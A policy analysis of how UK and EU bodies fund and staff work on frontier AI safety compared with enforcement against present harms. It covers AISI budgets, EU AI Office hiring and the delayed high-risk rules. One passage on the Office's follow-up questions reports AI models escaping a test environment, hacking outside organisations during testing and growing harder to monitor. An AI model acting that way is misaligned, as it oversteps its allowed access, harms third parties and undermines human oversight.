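AISI's funding then levelled off. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, which DSIT described as enough to maintain current operations. But at 2% inflation, the £60 million for 2029–30 would be worth only £56.5 million in 2026–27 prices.

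DSIT's (2026) spending plans show AISI's budget falling by £9 million, or 13%, in 2026–27, because its final budget for the previous year was slightly higher than planned. DSIT's total research budget rose by 3.5% at the same time. Ministers were not cutting everything else to fund AISI in those years.

That changed in October 2026, when the new chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the period the money covers. If it covers the three years from April 2027, AISI will have £100 million a year instead of £60 million. The same package includes £165 million for work on biological threats, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical computer systems, and £60 million for cyber defence.

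Displacement is therefore most likely to have happened in 2023, when the government created the taskforce, or in autumn 2026.

### What the regulators got

In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators deal with AI. UKTIN's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* describes the aim as helping them monitor and address risks in their sectors, for example with new tools for examining AI systems. This funding was aimed fairly directly at present harms.

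Computing's *Government pledges more than £100m of AI funding* calculated that £10 million shared equally among 90 regulators would give each about £111,000. That would pay for perhaps one specialist for a year or two. The government had already committed ten times the regulators' £10 million to the AI Safety Institute.

But the £10 million added to regulators' existing budgets, while AISI's money had to pay for everything it did. The £10 million was also part of a package of more than £100 million, of which £90 million went to new AI research hubs, so if regulators lost out to anything in that package, it was academic research.

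It is unclear how much of the £10 million regulators received. Before the July 2024 election, ministers were still deciding how to share it out, according to an answer published by Parallel Parliament. They expected to launch the fund that summer and allocate the money over two financial years. A new government took office after the election. If the fund then lapsed or shrank, regulators would have lost money even if none of it went to AISI.

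The next fund was smaller and had a different purpose. In September 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, offered regulators £2.7 million to build their AI skills so that they could streamline rules and help products reach the market faster, according to the government's announcement, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*. The projects involved the energy, aviation and nuclear regulators, and included using AI to analyse accident reports and running pilot schemes for managing nuclear waste (Greenberg, in *UK Offers £2.7M to Regulators for AI Training and Adoption*). Much of this work involved regulators using AI themselves. The announcement also included £11 million for companies developing tools to check AI systems, about four times the regulators' funding.

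A joint forum run by the ICO, Ofcom, the FCA and the competition regulator received £800,000 at about the same time. According to its announcement (DRCF, 2025), the forum would use the money to develop an online library of guidance for innovators. Clear guidance can prevent harm, but it won't help an investigator find out whether a bank's software discriminates.

A month later the government announced £8.9 million for 16 projects to cut red tape and speed up technologies such as delivery drones and AI in health care (Horton, 2025, *Government Backs Tech Innovation Drive To Transform Public Services*). In January 2026 ministers wrote to 19 regulators about enabling safe innovation with AI. DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators enable safe AI powered innovation* lists the ICO and the FCA among the recipients, but not the EHRC, the regulator most concerned with discrimination.

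In 2024 ministers talked about regulators monitoring risks, but by 2025 they mostly wanted faster approvals. Economic growth seems to have replaced enforcement as the purpose of this money, and frontier testing played little part in that change.

### Could ministers have moved AISI's money?

The regulators' total budgets look large beside AISI's, but most of the money comes from fees.

| Body | Approximate annual funding | Main source | Department before July 2026 | Department afterwards |
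|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £60 million (2026–27, before the October increase) | Taxes | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Ofcom | £231 million (2026–27) | Fees from companies it regulates | DSIT and the culture department | Culture department |
| ICO | £121 million (2026–27) | Fees from organisations that hold personal data | DSIT | Probably the culture department |
| FCA | £780 million (2025–26) | Levies on financial firms | Treasury | Treasury |
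| EHRC | £17 million (early 2020s) | Taxes | Cabinet Office | Probably the local government ministry |

The figures for Ofcom and the ICO are the income that DSIT expected them to keep. All four totals cover far more than AI. Each regulator's spending on AI is much harder to establish, and the government did not seem to know it in 2023. When an MP asked that May for each regulator's spending and staff on AI, the minister answered that officials were consulting regulators to understand their relative capability (Scully (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

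The FCA's levies and the fees that pay for most of the ICO's work were never available to AISI, and abolishing AISI would not have increased them. Ministers can raise the ICO's fees without cutting anything else, and they did so in February 2025, by about 30%. The smallest organisations' annual fee went from £40 to £52.

DSIT had a partly shared pool of money. One line in its accounts covered AI, Ofcom and the ICO together, although it did not name AISI. A minister who wanted to increase the ICO's budget for AI investigations could have looked there for the money.

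Treasury rules made it harder to move money from AISI to a regulator such as the ICO. DSIT counted AISI's £60 million as research, which it treated as capital spending. A regulator's wages and legal fees are day-to-day spending, and departments need the Treasury's permission to turn capital into day-to-day money. DSIT switched £21.5 million this way in 2026–27 to pay for cloud computing, so switching a few million pounds from AISI to the ICO was possible, though DSIT's plans contain no sign that anyone proposed it.

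The regulators do not appear to have gained from the £9 million fall in AISI's budget in 2026–27. Some of that money might have gone to them if they had been competing with AISI for it. The day-to-day budget in the line that covered AI, Ofcom and the ICO rose by £59.5 million, but DSIT attributed the increase mainly to training for young people, cyber resilience and help for people who lack digital skills. The line's capital budget rose by £212.8 million, mostly for computing power and investment in British AI companies.

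AISI's more obvious rivals for funding were the government's other AI investments. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that AISI's £240 million came out of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which also had to cover a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research and up to £500 million for a unit that invests in British AI firms. If AISI had received less, the money would more likely have gone to computer chips than to investigators at regulators.

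The EHRC could more plausibly have lost money to AISI, because the EHRC is small and funded by taxes. Moving £3 million from AISI would have increased the EHRC's budget by nearly 18%. But the EHRC had a budget of about £70 million when it opened in 2007, and most of the decline came long before the taskforce existed, so AISI could at most have made a recovery less likely.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, while online safety and telecoms would go to the culture department. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that the culture department alone would now oversee Ofcom. *Review of UK data protection regulator handed to govt's culture department* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the department also took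 over an independent review of the ICO, which suggests that it now sponsors the ICO as well.

In the same reorganisation, the government's equality office left the Cabinet Office for the local government ministry just as AISI arrived. So AISI and the equality office, which oversees the EHRC, never shared a parent department for long. Only the Treasury, or the cabinet as a whole, can now easily shift money between AISI and any of the four regulators.

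This makes the October 2026 package the best remaining candidate for a case where funding AISI displaced money for regulators. The Treasury's list of AI security spending includes nothing for the ICO or the EHRC, and Healey could have given them some of the £120 million. But he could also have spent it on many other things. Showing displacement would require evidence that the Treasury rejected a Budget proposal for regulators in order to fund AISI instead.

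### What MPs and researchers said about regulators' capacity

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, argued in July 2023 that existing regulators left large parts of the economy unregulated or only partly regulated. It wanted the government to give regulators more money to deal with AI. Tarran (2024) reports in *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities* that by February 2024 critics were saying ministers had been "too slow" to equip regulators.

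The House of Lords communications committee came closest to claiming that frontier testing had taken resources from regulators. That same month it said the government had moved too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety, and it asked ministers to give more attention to near-term risks. But its complaint was mainly about strategy and attention, and it was at least as worried about missed economic opportunities. In May 2024 the Commons science committee called the £10 million for regulators clearly insufficient and asked the next government to agree further support with them, which would not have required a cut to AISI.

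Successive governments have mostly agreed that regulators need more capacity, but the sums have stayed small. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) repeated a commitment to prepare regulators for both the opportunities and the risks of AI. *AI regulation in the UK*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, finds that regulators outside the joint forum have been slower to respond to AI. Pay is another obstacle, since AISI can offer specialists more than most public bodies do.

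By November 2026, the Commons business committee was asking the government to protect and strengthen AISI's expertise, and was also proposing a framework of digital rights and better ways for people to get compensation. Its members evidently did not think ministers had to choose between addressing present harms and frontier risks.

### Why AISI stopped focusing on bias

When AISI opened in November 2023, the government said it would examine risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to loss of human control. In February 2025 Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

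Kyle (2025) told the Commons science committee in a letter that the AI Security Institute's new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), which reposts the announcement, gives national security and crime prevention as the reasons for the change.

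The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the same staff and money for all its work, so dropping its work on bias may have left more time for testing models for dangerous abilities. But AISI also took more interest in fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms too. This suggests that the government was sorting risks by whether they involved crime or security. AISI still lists some broader social questions among its research areas, including how AI might influence people's views.

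Politics probably also mattered. Kyle announced the change days after an international AI summit in Paris, where Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. The Trump administration was hostile to work on bias, and British ministers had reason to stay on good terms with it because AISI depends on American companies for access to their models. There is no direct evidence that this was Kyle's motive.

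Leaving bias to the ICO and the EHRC, which have legal powers that AISI lacks, would have been sensible if ministers had given them the means to deal with it. But the main AI fund for regulators that year was the £2.7 million meant to speed up approvals.

### The frontier bill that never came

The Conservative government argued in February 2024 that the most advanced general-purpose systems should eventually face binding rules. Labour's election manifesto that summer promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The July 2024 King's Speech, which set out the new government's plans for laws, said ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation but named no bill. Ministers then repeatedly delayed the legislation.

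In October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). That month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised stronger safeguards against advanced AI (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). The government also proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

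The clause could give the government some of the powers AISI lacks without needing its own slot in the legislative calendar. But it isn't the law Labour promised. In November, the Commons business committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow frontier AI (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He argued that such a law could make Britain lose access to the best models.

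Parliament has spent much more time on online harms than on frontier risk. Ministers never introduced the promised bill, so it took no debating time from any other. Drafting it may have kept officials from other work, but several measures on present harms got through in the meantime. DSIT's annual report lists laws or planned laws against AI "nudification" apps and intimate deepfakes, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to bring more chatbots under rules on illegal content.

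Efforts to regulate automated decisions about jobs, credit and public services made less progress. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones introduced a bill to regulate public bodies' use of algorithms, and the Conservative Chris Holmes introduced one to create a central AI authority. Bills from individual members seldom become law without the government's support, whether or not a frontier bill is competing for time.

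The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on decisions that computers make about people without human involvement, which suggests that the government did not want tighter rules on such decisions. Ministers were therefore unlikely to pass a strict automated-decision bill, even if they had never promised a frontier AI bill.

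## Inside the EU AI Office, do frontier safety and other enforcement compete for posts?

Unlike the American and British testing centres, the EU AI Office both supervises frontier models and acts against harms such as deceptive chatbots. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and its managers can choose which of the two jobs to give the next recruit.

### Two enforcement units out of six

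The Commission formed the Office in 2024 by restructuring an existing AI unit, according to Kroet (2024). The Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units and two advisers. Four of the units mainly promote AI or coordinate policy, covering robotics and research, innovation, health, and uses of AI for the public good. The other two enforce the AI Act.

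According to TechRepublic's *What is the EU’s AI Office?*, the Regulation and Compliance unit is responsible for making sure the Act applies the same way across the EU, investigating breaches and imposing penalties. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the AI Safety unit examines how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

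The two units do not exactly match the two agendas. The Office investigates in mixed teams, so a case against a frontier developer needs lawyers as well as people who can test models. Developers of the most advanced models also have extra duties to guard against "systemic risks", which include manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Jan Brauner, the first member of the AI Safety unit, had argued in 2023 that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

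### How the Office grew

Published staff counts differ mainly because they cover different groups of people.

| Date | Whole Office | AI Safety | Both enforcement units |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 60, with 140 planned | no figure | no figure |
| December 2024 | about 85 | no figure | about 30 working on the Act |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | no figure | no figure |
| Mid-2026 | more than 140 | more than 40 | no figure |
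| Late July 2026 | no figure | 36 | 71 |
| End of 2027, if recruitment goes to plan | no figure | no figure | about 111 |

At its launch, the Office planned to have 140 staff, some 80 of whom the Commission had yet to recruit. The December 2024 figures come from *Getting serious about AI rules* by Axel Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff by autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. But *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that in mid-2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, put the total at "more than 140", which means the Office had taken two years to reach the size it announced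 at its launch.

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. This is probably AI Safety, for which Virkkunen had given a figure of more than 40. Some people may have left in between, or the lower count may exclude some temporary staff. Regulation and Compliance also enforces the Act, so 36 is not the Office's whole enforcement staff. Politis reports 71 people in the two units together, which leaves roughly 30 to 35 in Regulation and Compliance.

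The two units were of similar size when enforcement began, but whether they grew equally is less clear. If most of the 30 people Voss counted in 2024 worked in Regulation and Compliance, nearly all the growth since then went to AI Safety, but if they were evenly split, both units roughly doubled. The rest of the Office also grew, from about 55 people to about 70, so it did not shrink to make room for enforcement.

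In 2025 the AI Office was probably limited more by difficulty filling posts than by a shortage of them. That autumn it still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, and low pay and slow procedures were holding up recruitment. Hiring a model evaluator was therefore unlikely to stop it from hiring a lawyer.

### Who decides where a post goes

The European Parliament and the member states' governments agree the EU's budget each year, within a seven-year plan that limits each broad category of spending. The budget authorises a set number of permanent posts for officials. Departments can also hire contract agents for fixed terms, and can pay them from the administrative part of a spending programme.

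The AI Office's AI Safety unit and its Regulation and Compliance unit will draw their next recruits from the same pool. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract posts, mainly in these two enforcement units, which the Commission expected to fill during 2027. Neither unit has a quota, and each recruit's placement will depend on the person's strengths and the Office's "evolving needs". If AI Safety took 25 of the 40 people, Regulation and Compliance could get at most 15.

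Frontier safety and other enforcement need different skills, which limits competition for posts, but managers can choose how many people of each kind to hire. The Commission is looking for lawyers, paralegals, operations staff and technology specialists. The technology specialists cover both agendas and include experts on loss of control and weapons, auditors, and social scientists who study AI's effects on society.

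The immediate effect of the planned hiring at the AI Office would be less money for AI development and adoption. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act that would give the Office more to supervise. In the financial statement attached to the proposal, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission estimated that the extra work would require 53 full-time equivalents. It planned to fund the new staff from the Digital Europe Programme, which supports the development and use of digital technology, with €6.3 million coming from the programme's AI budget line in 2027.

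The financial statement divided the 53 people into 38 additional staff and 15 whom the Office would move from other tasks. Earlier that month Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, had reported a plan to hire 53 more staff. Fortune (2026), like the financial statement, gave 38 as the size of the expansion. The 40 or so posts advertised for 2027 are probably mostly these 38.

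The 15 transfers are the best evidence of displacement inside the Office. The Commission said that existing staff were already "fully allocated" to implementing the AI Act, so moving any of them would take time from other work. Five of the 15 were to be officials and five were to be contract agents with legal or procedural expertise. Another three would run a "sandbox", where companies can test new AI under supervision before selling it, and two would manage IT tools. This list suggests that the transfers would mostly take up legal and administrative time and draw few people from frontier testing. They also weren't meant to expand frontier testing, since the new work was to supervise AI products.

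Late hiring made the shortage worse. The Commission had budgeted for six months of extra staff in 2026, but the advertised posts will be filled in 2027. The Office's new duties began on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Until the recruits arrive, existing staff have to do much of the new work alongside their old work.

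### Present harms move into the same office

The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which are products built with one or more models. The Office was already solely responsible for supervising general-purpose models. Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it also supervises systems built on such a model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the underlying model.

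Grok, the chatbot whose sexualised images came up in the British Parliament, falls under both rules because xAI makes the chatbot and its model, and because Grok is built into the social network X. From 2 December 2026, the same law bans systems that generate images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of people without their consent. The AI Office, which also watches for loss of control, is now responsible for cases where a company breaks that ban with a chatbot built on its own model.

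Much of the work against discrimination stays outside the AI Office. If a small company builds a hiring tool on another developer's model, a national authority supervises it. If a frontier developer sells its own hiring tool, the AI Office supervises the developer, but an unrelated employer that uses the tool still answers to a national authority. National authorities also supervise many systems provided by banks, police forces and border agencies, along with AI used in courts and critical infrastructure. A European case like the Massachusetts student loan case would therefore be unlikely to reach the Office.

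The new duties could still take time from frontier safety, though most critics fear that frontier safety will take time from other enforcement. A national authority can ask the Office to act against a system, and the Office then has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. Individuals can also report companies through a complaint tool that the Office launched in the summer. A team with a deadline for answering a complaint about a chatbot may postpone research on testing models for dangerous abilities, which usually has no deadline.

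The Commission expects some of the work to serve both frontier safety and other enforcement. In its financial statement, it argued that staff who had evaluated a model would understand the products built on it, and that handling cases about those products in Brussels would give national authorities more time for other cases. The first argument is plausible for a chatbot that produces illegal images, because an investigator needs to know how easily users can get around the model's safeguards. It is weaker for a hiring tool, because the investigator mainly needs data on who got an interview.

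The extra work is also arriving in stages. The Office can already enforce the Act's bans on certain practices and its rules on labelling AI content. But the same amending law postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, until December 2027, by which time the 40 recruits should be in place.

### What the Office asked first

The Office also gained powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and request access to its source code, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

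The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that more than 30 companies received them. One group of questions dealt with safety and security, and another with copyright and transparency, according to Kurs' *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. Developers of models that might pose systemic risks had to answer additional questions about their duties to manage those risks.

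On this evidence, the Office did not set copyright aside to concentrate on catastrophic risks. But its requests closely follow the duties that the Act already imposes, so they are weak evidence of what officials would choose to work on if they had to drop something. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep certain documents, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, while only developers of the most advanced models have extra safety duties. The requests contain little about discrimination because the rules most relevant to it are not yet in force.

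The Office's follow-up questions were more clearly about frontier risk. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked both developers how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It had also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Office would probably have asked about such incidents however it divided its staff.

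The Office also kept working on present harms. That month it published a draft form, prepared with help from the EU's rights agency, for assessing how a high-risk system might affect people's fundamental rights. Some organisations will have to complete the assessment before they put such systems into use. The form is due to become compulsory in December 2027, so officials were spending time on it more than a year ahead, while they were also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic.

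### Is the Office too small for both?

Voss has criticised the Office's size since 2024. He wanted more than 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025, most of them working on the most advanced models. In July 2026 the units had 71 people, just over a third of that. He also complained that the 80 extra staff promised for implementing the Act seemed to be spread across the Office, including its work on international coordination and AI for societal good. The contest for posts that Voss saw was therefore between enforcement and the Office's other tasks. In autumn 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, he said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

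Pour Demain, a think tank, has proposed at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Eight think tanks backed that number in an open letter in September 2026, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article. Christoph, writing before the Omnibus became law, called the Office badly under-resourced and warned that its additional duties would make the problem worse.

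The Office could not expand AI Safety from 36 people to 160 by taking staff from Regulation and Compliance. Even if AI Safety absorbed that entire unit and all 40 planned recruits, it would have only about 111 people. The proposal therefore depends on a larger budget. In its financial statement, the Commission allowed about €101,000 a year for each additional staff member, so the extra 124 people would cost roughly €12.5 million a year. That is about twice what the Commission planned to take from the Digital Europe AI line in 2027.

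Virkkunen gave these figures in the Commission's reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. She said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency was also helping. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the Office lacks expertise, but it does not show that 40 people are enough to supervise more than 30 developers. It also leaves out the staff needed for the Office's new work on AI products.

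The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office "adequate resources", but it sets no figure and leaves the decision to the normal budget process. Its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the posts advertised in July are on one-year contracts that the Commission can extend to a total of six years. The Commission has reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the next seven-year plan. If it cancels, neither unit will get the posts they are waiting to share.

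## Why are the EU's high-risk rules late while its rules for general-purpose models are in force?

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission would begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI models and when duties would begin for most *high-risk systems*. The Act uses that term for AI used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit and policing, or as a safety part of regulated products. Enforcement of the model rules began on time, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force six days earlier, postponed the high-risk duties.

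As a result, the EU's most detailed rules on biased hiring software will start more than a year after its officials began questioning frontier developers. This timing is consistent with the criticism that work on catastrophic risk takes effort away from present harms, but the hiring rules could also be late for reasons unrelated to the rules for general-purpose models.

### What the amendment postponed

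The new dates in the table come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
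| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Stand-alone systems therefore got 16 extra months and systems inside products got 12. Some systems will be exempt for longer, because a company that has lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could qualify, so the delay also increases the number of systems with this exemption.

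The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have started the high-risk duties six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that companies had the technical guidance they needed. The dates now in law would have been the latest possible start dates. The final version has a fixed timeline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, but the duties will not start early if the guidance is ready early.

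### Who enforces which rules

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes how this national work is divided. A *notifying authority* approves the independent organisations that assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. A *market surveillance authority* checks systems already on the market.

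The market surveillance authorities can obtain a company's documents, data sets and source code, order it to fix a problem, and impose penalties. They also take complaints from the public, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, counts regulators that already check toys, lifts, fertilisers and other products that might one day contain AI. The list includes Greece's recycling agency. CMS argues that one regulator could not do all this work, because supervising a bank now requires supervising how it uses AI. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) found only 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries, probably because its database covers only bodies with a dedicated role under the Act.

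The Act also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities, obtain the documents that companies keep under the Act about stand-alone high-risk systems, if they need them for their work. An equality body investigating a hiring tool could use this power to find out how the developer tested it for bias. Under the Commission's proposal, these bodies would send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which would have to respond.

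CMS counts 208 of these rights bodies, and every member state has named at least one. But companies don't have to produce most of the documents until December 2027, so the rights bodies have little to request yet. The Act requires governments to give market surveillance and notifying authorities adequate money and staff, but that requirement doesn't cover the rights bodies, so an ombudsman with a new power to read technical files may have nobody who can understand them.

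### How ready the national authorities are

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance and notifying authorities. Five weeks before the deadline, Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, sent them a reminder (European Commission, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Marcelin reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. A copy from that spring marks three of the eight, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision.

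The list makes governments look somewhat slower than they were. It omitted Finland, which had a law naming its authorities in force by January 2026. A fuller count in June 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, found that nine states had named both kinds of authority. Another 12 had named one or had a proposal under way, and six had named neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Germany's law came into force on 29 July, which probably brings the number that have named both to ten.

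Even that total is uncertain. The institute counts Denmark among the nine because of a 2025 law, but the Danish newspaper article *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026) reported in August that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor. The 2025 law may not have covered the rules that began to apply in August.

Four countries show how different the arrangements are. The table mostly follows the institute's survey.

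| Country | Main enforcers | Legal position | Rights bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 15 existing regulators, with a national AI office planned to coordinate them | in force since 2025 | 9 |
| Spain | a dedicated AI agency, with sector regulators | agency founded in 2023; wider law still a draft in June 2026 | 20 |
| Germany | the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy | in force since 29 July 2026 | 20 |
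| Netherlands | ten sector authorities, two of them coordinating | draft law published in April 2026 | 6 |

Ireland announced in September 2025 that it was among the few states fully ready to enforce the Act, as Kroet reported. It had named its authorities, but that is little evidence that they had anyone who could examine a hiring model. Germany chose one main body, which will also be the central office for complaints, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. The TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, welcomed that choice in *KI-MIG* but asked the government to build up capable supervision quickly. Its members sell product testing, so they have a commercial interest in a working system.

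Staff and budget figures would show how ready these authorities are. The Act requires governments to report them to the Commission, and in his letter Viola also asked for an assessment of whether the resources were adequate. The institute's survey describes each country's legal arrangements but gives no such figures, so it cannot show whether Spain's dedicated agency has more capacity than Ireland's 15 regulators.

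Even good figures would be hard to compare, because a dedicated agency can count its employees, while an Irish medicines inspector might spend one day a week on AI. If Irish or Dutch regulators run short of time for AI, the most likely reason is their older duties, such as checking medicines or supervising banks. National authorities do not supervise frontier models under the Act, so their AI teams could not free up time by cutting frontier work.

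### Late standards and slow governments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay of the high-risk rules to late technical standards and late preparations by national governments. According to the regulation, these together made complying with the Act more burdensome than expected.

Standards matter because the Act's requirements are broad. For example, a company must look for and correct bias in a high-risk system, but the law does not specify which tests to run or how large a disparity is acceptable. European standards organisations write technical standards that are more detailed. Once the EU has formally published a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the corresponding requirement. Without one, each company has to work out what will satisfy regulators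 in 27 countries.

The Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on high-risk systems, according to foxxelabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*, which summarises a report by Euractiv. In July its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

The rules for models depended on fewer people, which is a good explanation for why they were ready and the high-risk rules were not. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and the Commission's AI Office was responsible for getting that code written. The Office did not have to wait for the standards organisations, and no national parliament had to pass a law before the Commission could start enforcing.

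Governments' failure to name authorities is a weaker reason for postponing companies' duties. The Act's first bans, on practices such as social scoring, began in February 2025, six months before governments had to name anyone to enforce them. Model developers also had duties for a year before the Commission could fine them, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business news site Yicai. The EU could have given makers of high-risk systems a similar year of duties without fines.

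National delays were a more serious obstacle for systems that need an outside assessment before sale, such as some medical devices. A country without a notifying authority cannot approve new assessors, so manufacturers may have to wait for the few in other countries. But outside assessment is required mainly for regulated products and some biometric systems. The maker of a CV-sorting program would normally assess it in-house, so a shortage of assessors doesn't explain why the rules for hiring tools were delayed.

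### Pressure to help European industry

Uuk summarises a *New York Times* article by Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang, who concluded from more than 20 interviews that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. The Commission's proposal supports their conclusion. In it, the Commission presents the Omnibus as part of a programme to strengthen European competitiveness and lighten regulation, and estimates that the changes could save businesses, public bodies and the public €297 million to €433 million.

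Several changes in the Omnibus also had little to do with late standards, and a delay alone would not have required them. The Omnibus extends concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones and narrows the definition of a safety component, so fewer products will contain a high-risk system. It also moves most of the requirements for AI in machinery from the AI Act to machinery law.

The original Act required developers to list a product in a public database if they concluded that it was not high-risk even though it was used in a sensitive area. The Commission proposed abolishing that duty, but the Parliament and the member states kept it in a simpler form, calling registration crucial for public accountability.

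Worries about competitiveness don't fully explain the delay. If they were the only cause, the EU would probably have postponed the model rules too, since frontier developers also complain about regulation. A common cause, in the sense used earlier, would have affected both agendas, but these worries delayed only the high-risk rules. Most likely, late standards gave the EU a real problem with the high-risk rules, and worries about competitiveness led it to choose a long postponement over other solutions, such as writing temporary technical rules itself or delaying only the fines.

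When the Commission made its proposal in November 2025, the model rules had applied to developers for more than three months. Suspending duties that companies are already meeting is politically harder than postponing duties that have not begun.

### Did the code of practice take up too much time?

The remaining explanation is that the code of practice for general-purpose models took staff time away from the guidance on high-risk systems. The AI Office helps to prepare both, and it had few staff in 2024 and 2025. Its lawyers might have finished the guidance on time if they had not been busy with the code. This reason does not appear in the official texts, but the Commission would have been unlikely to publicise it.

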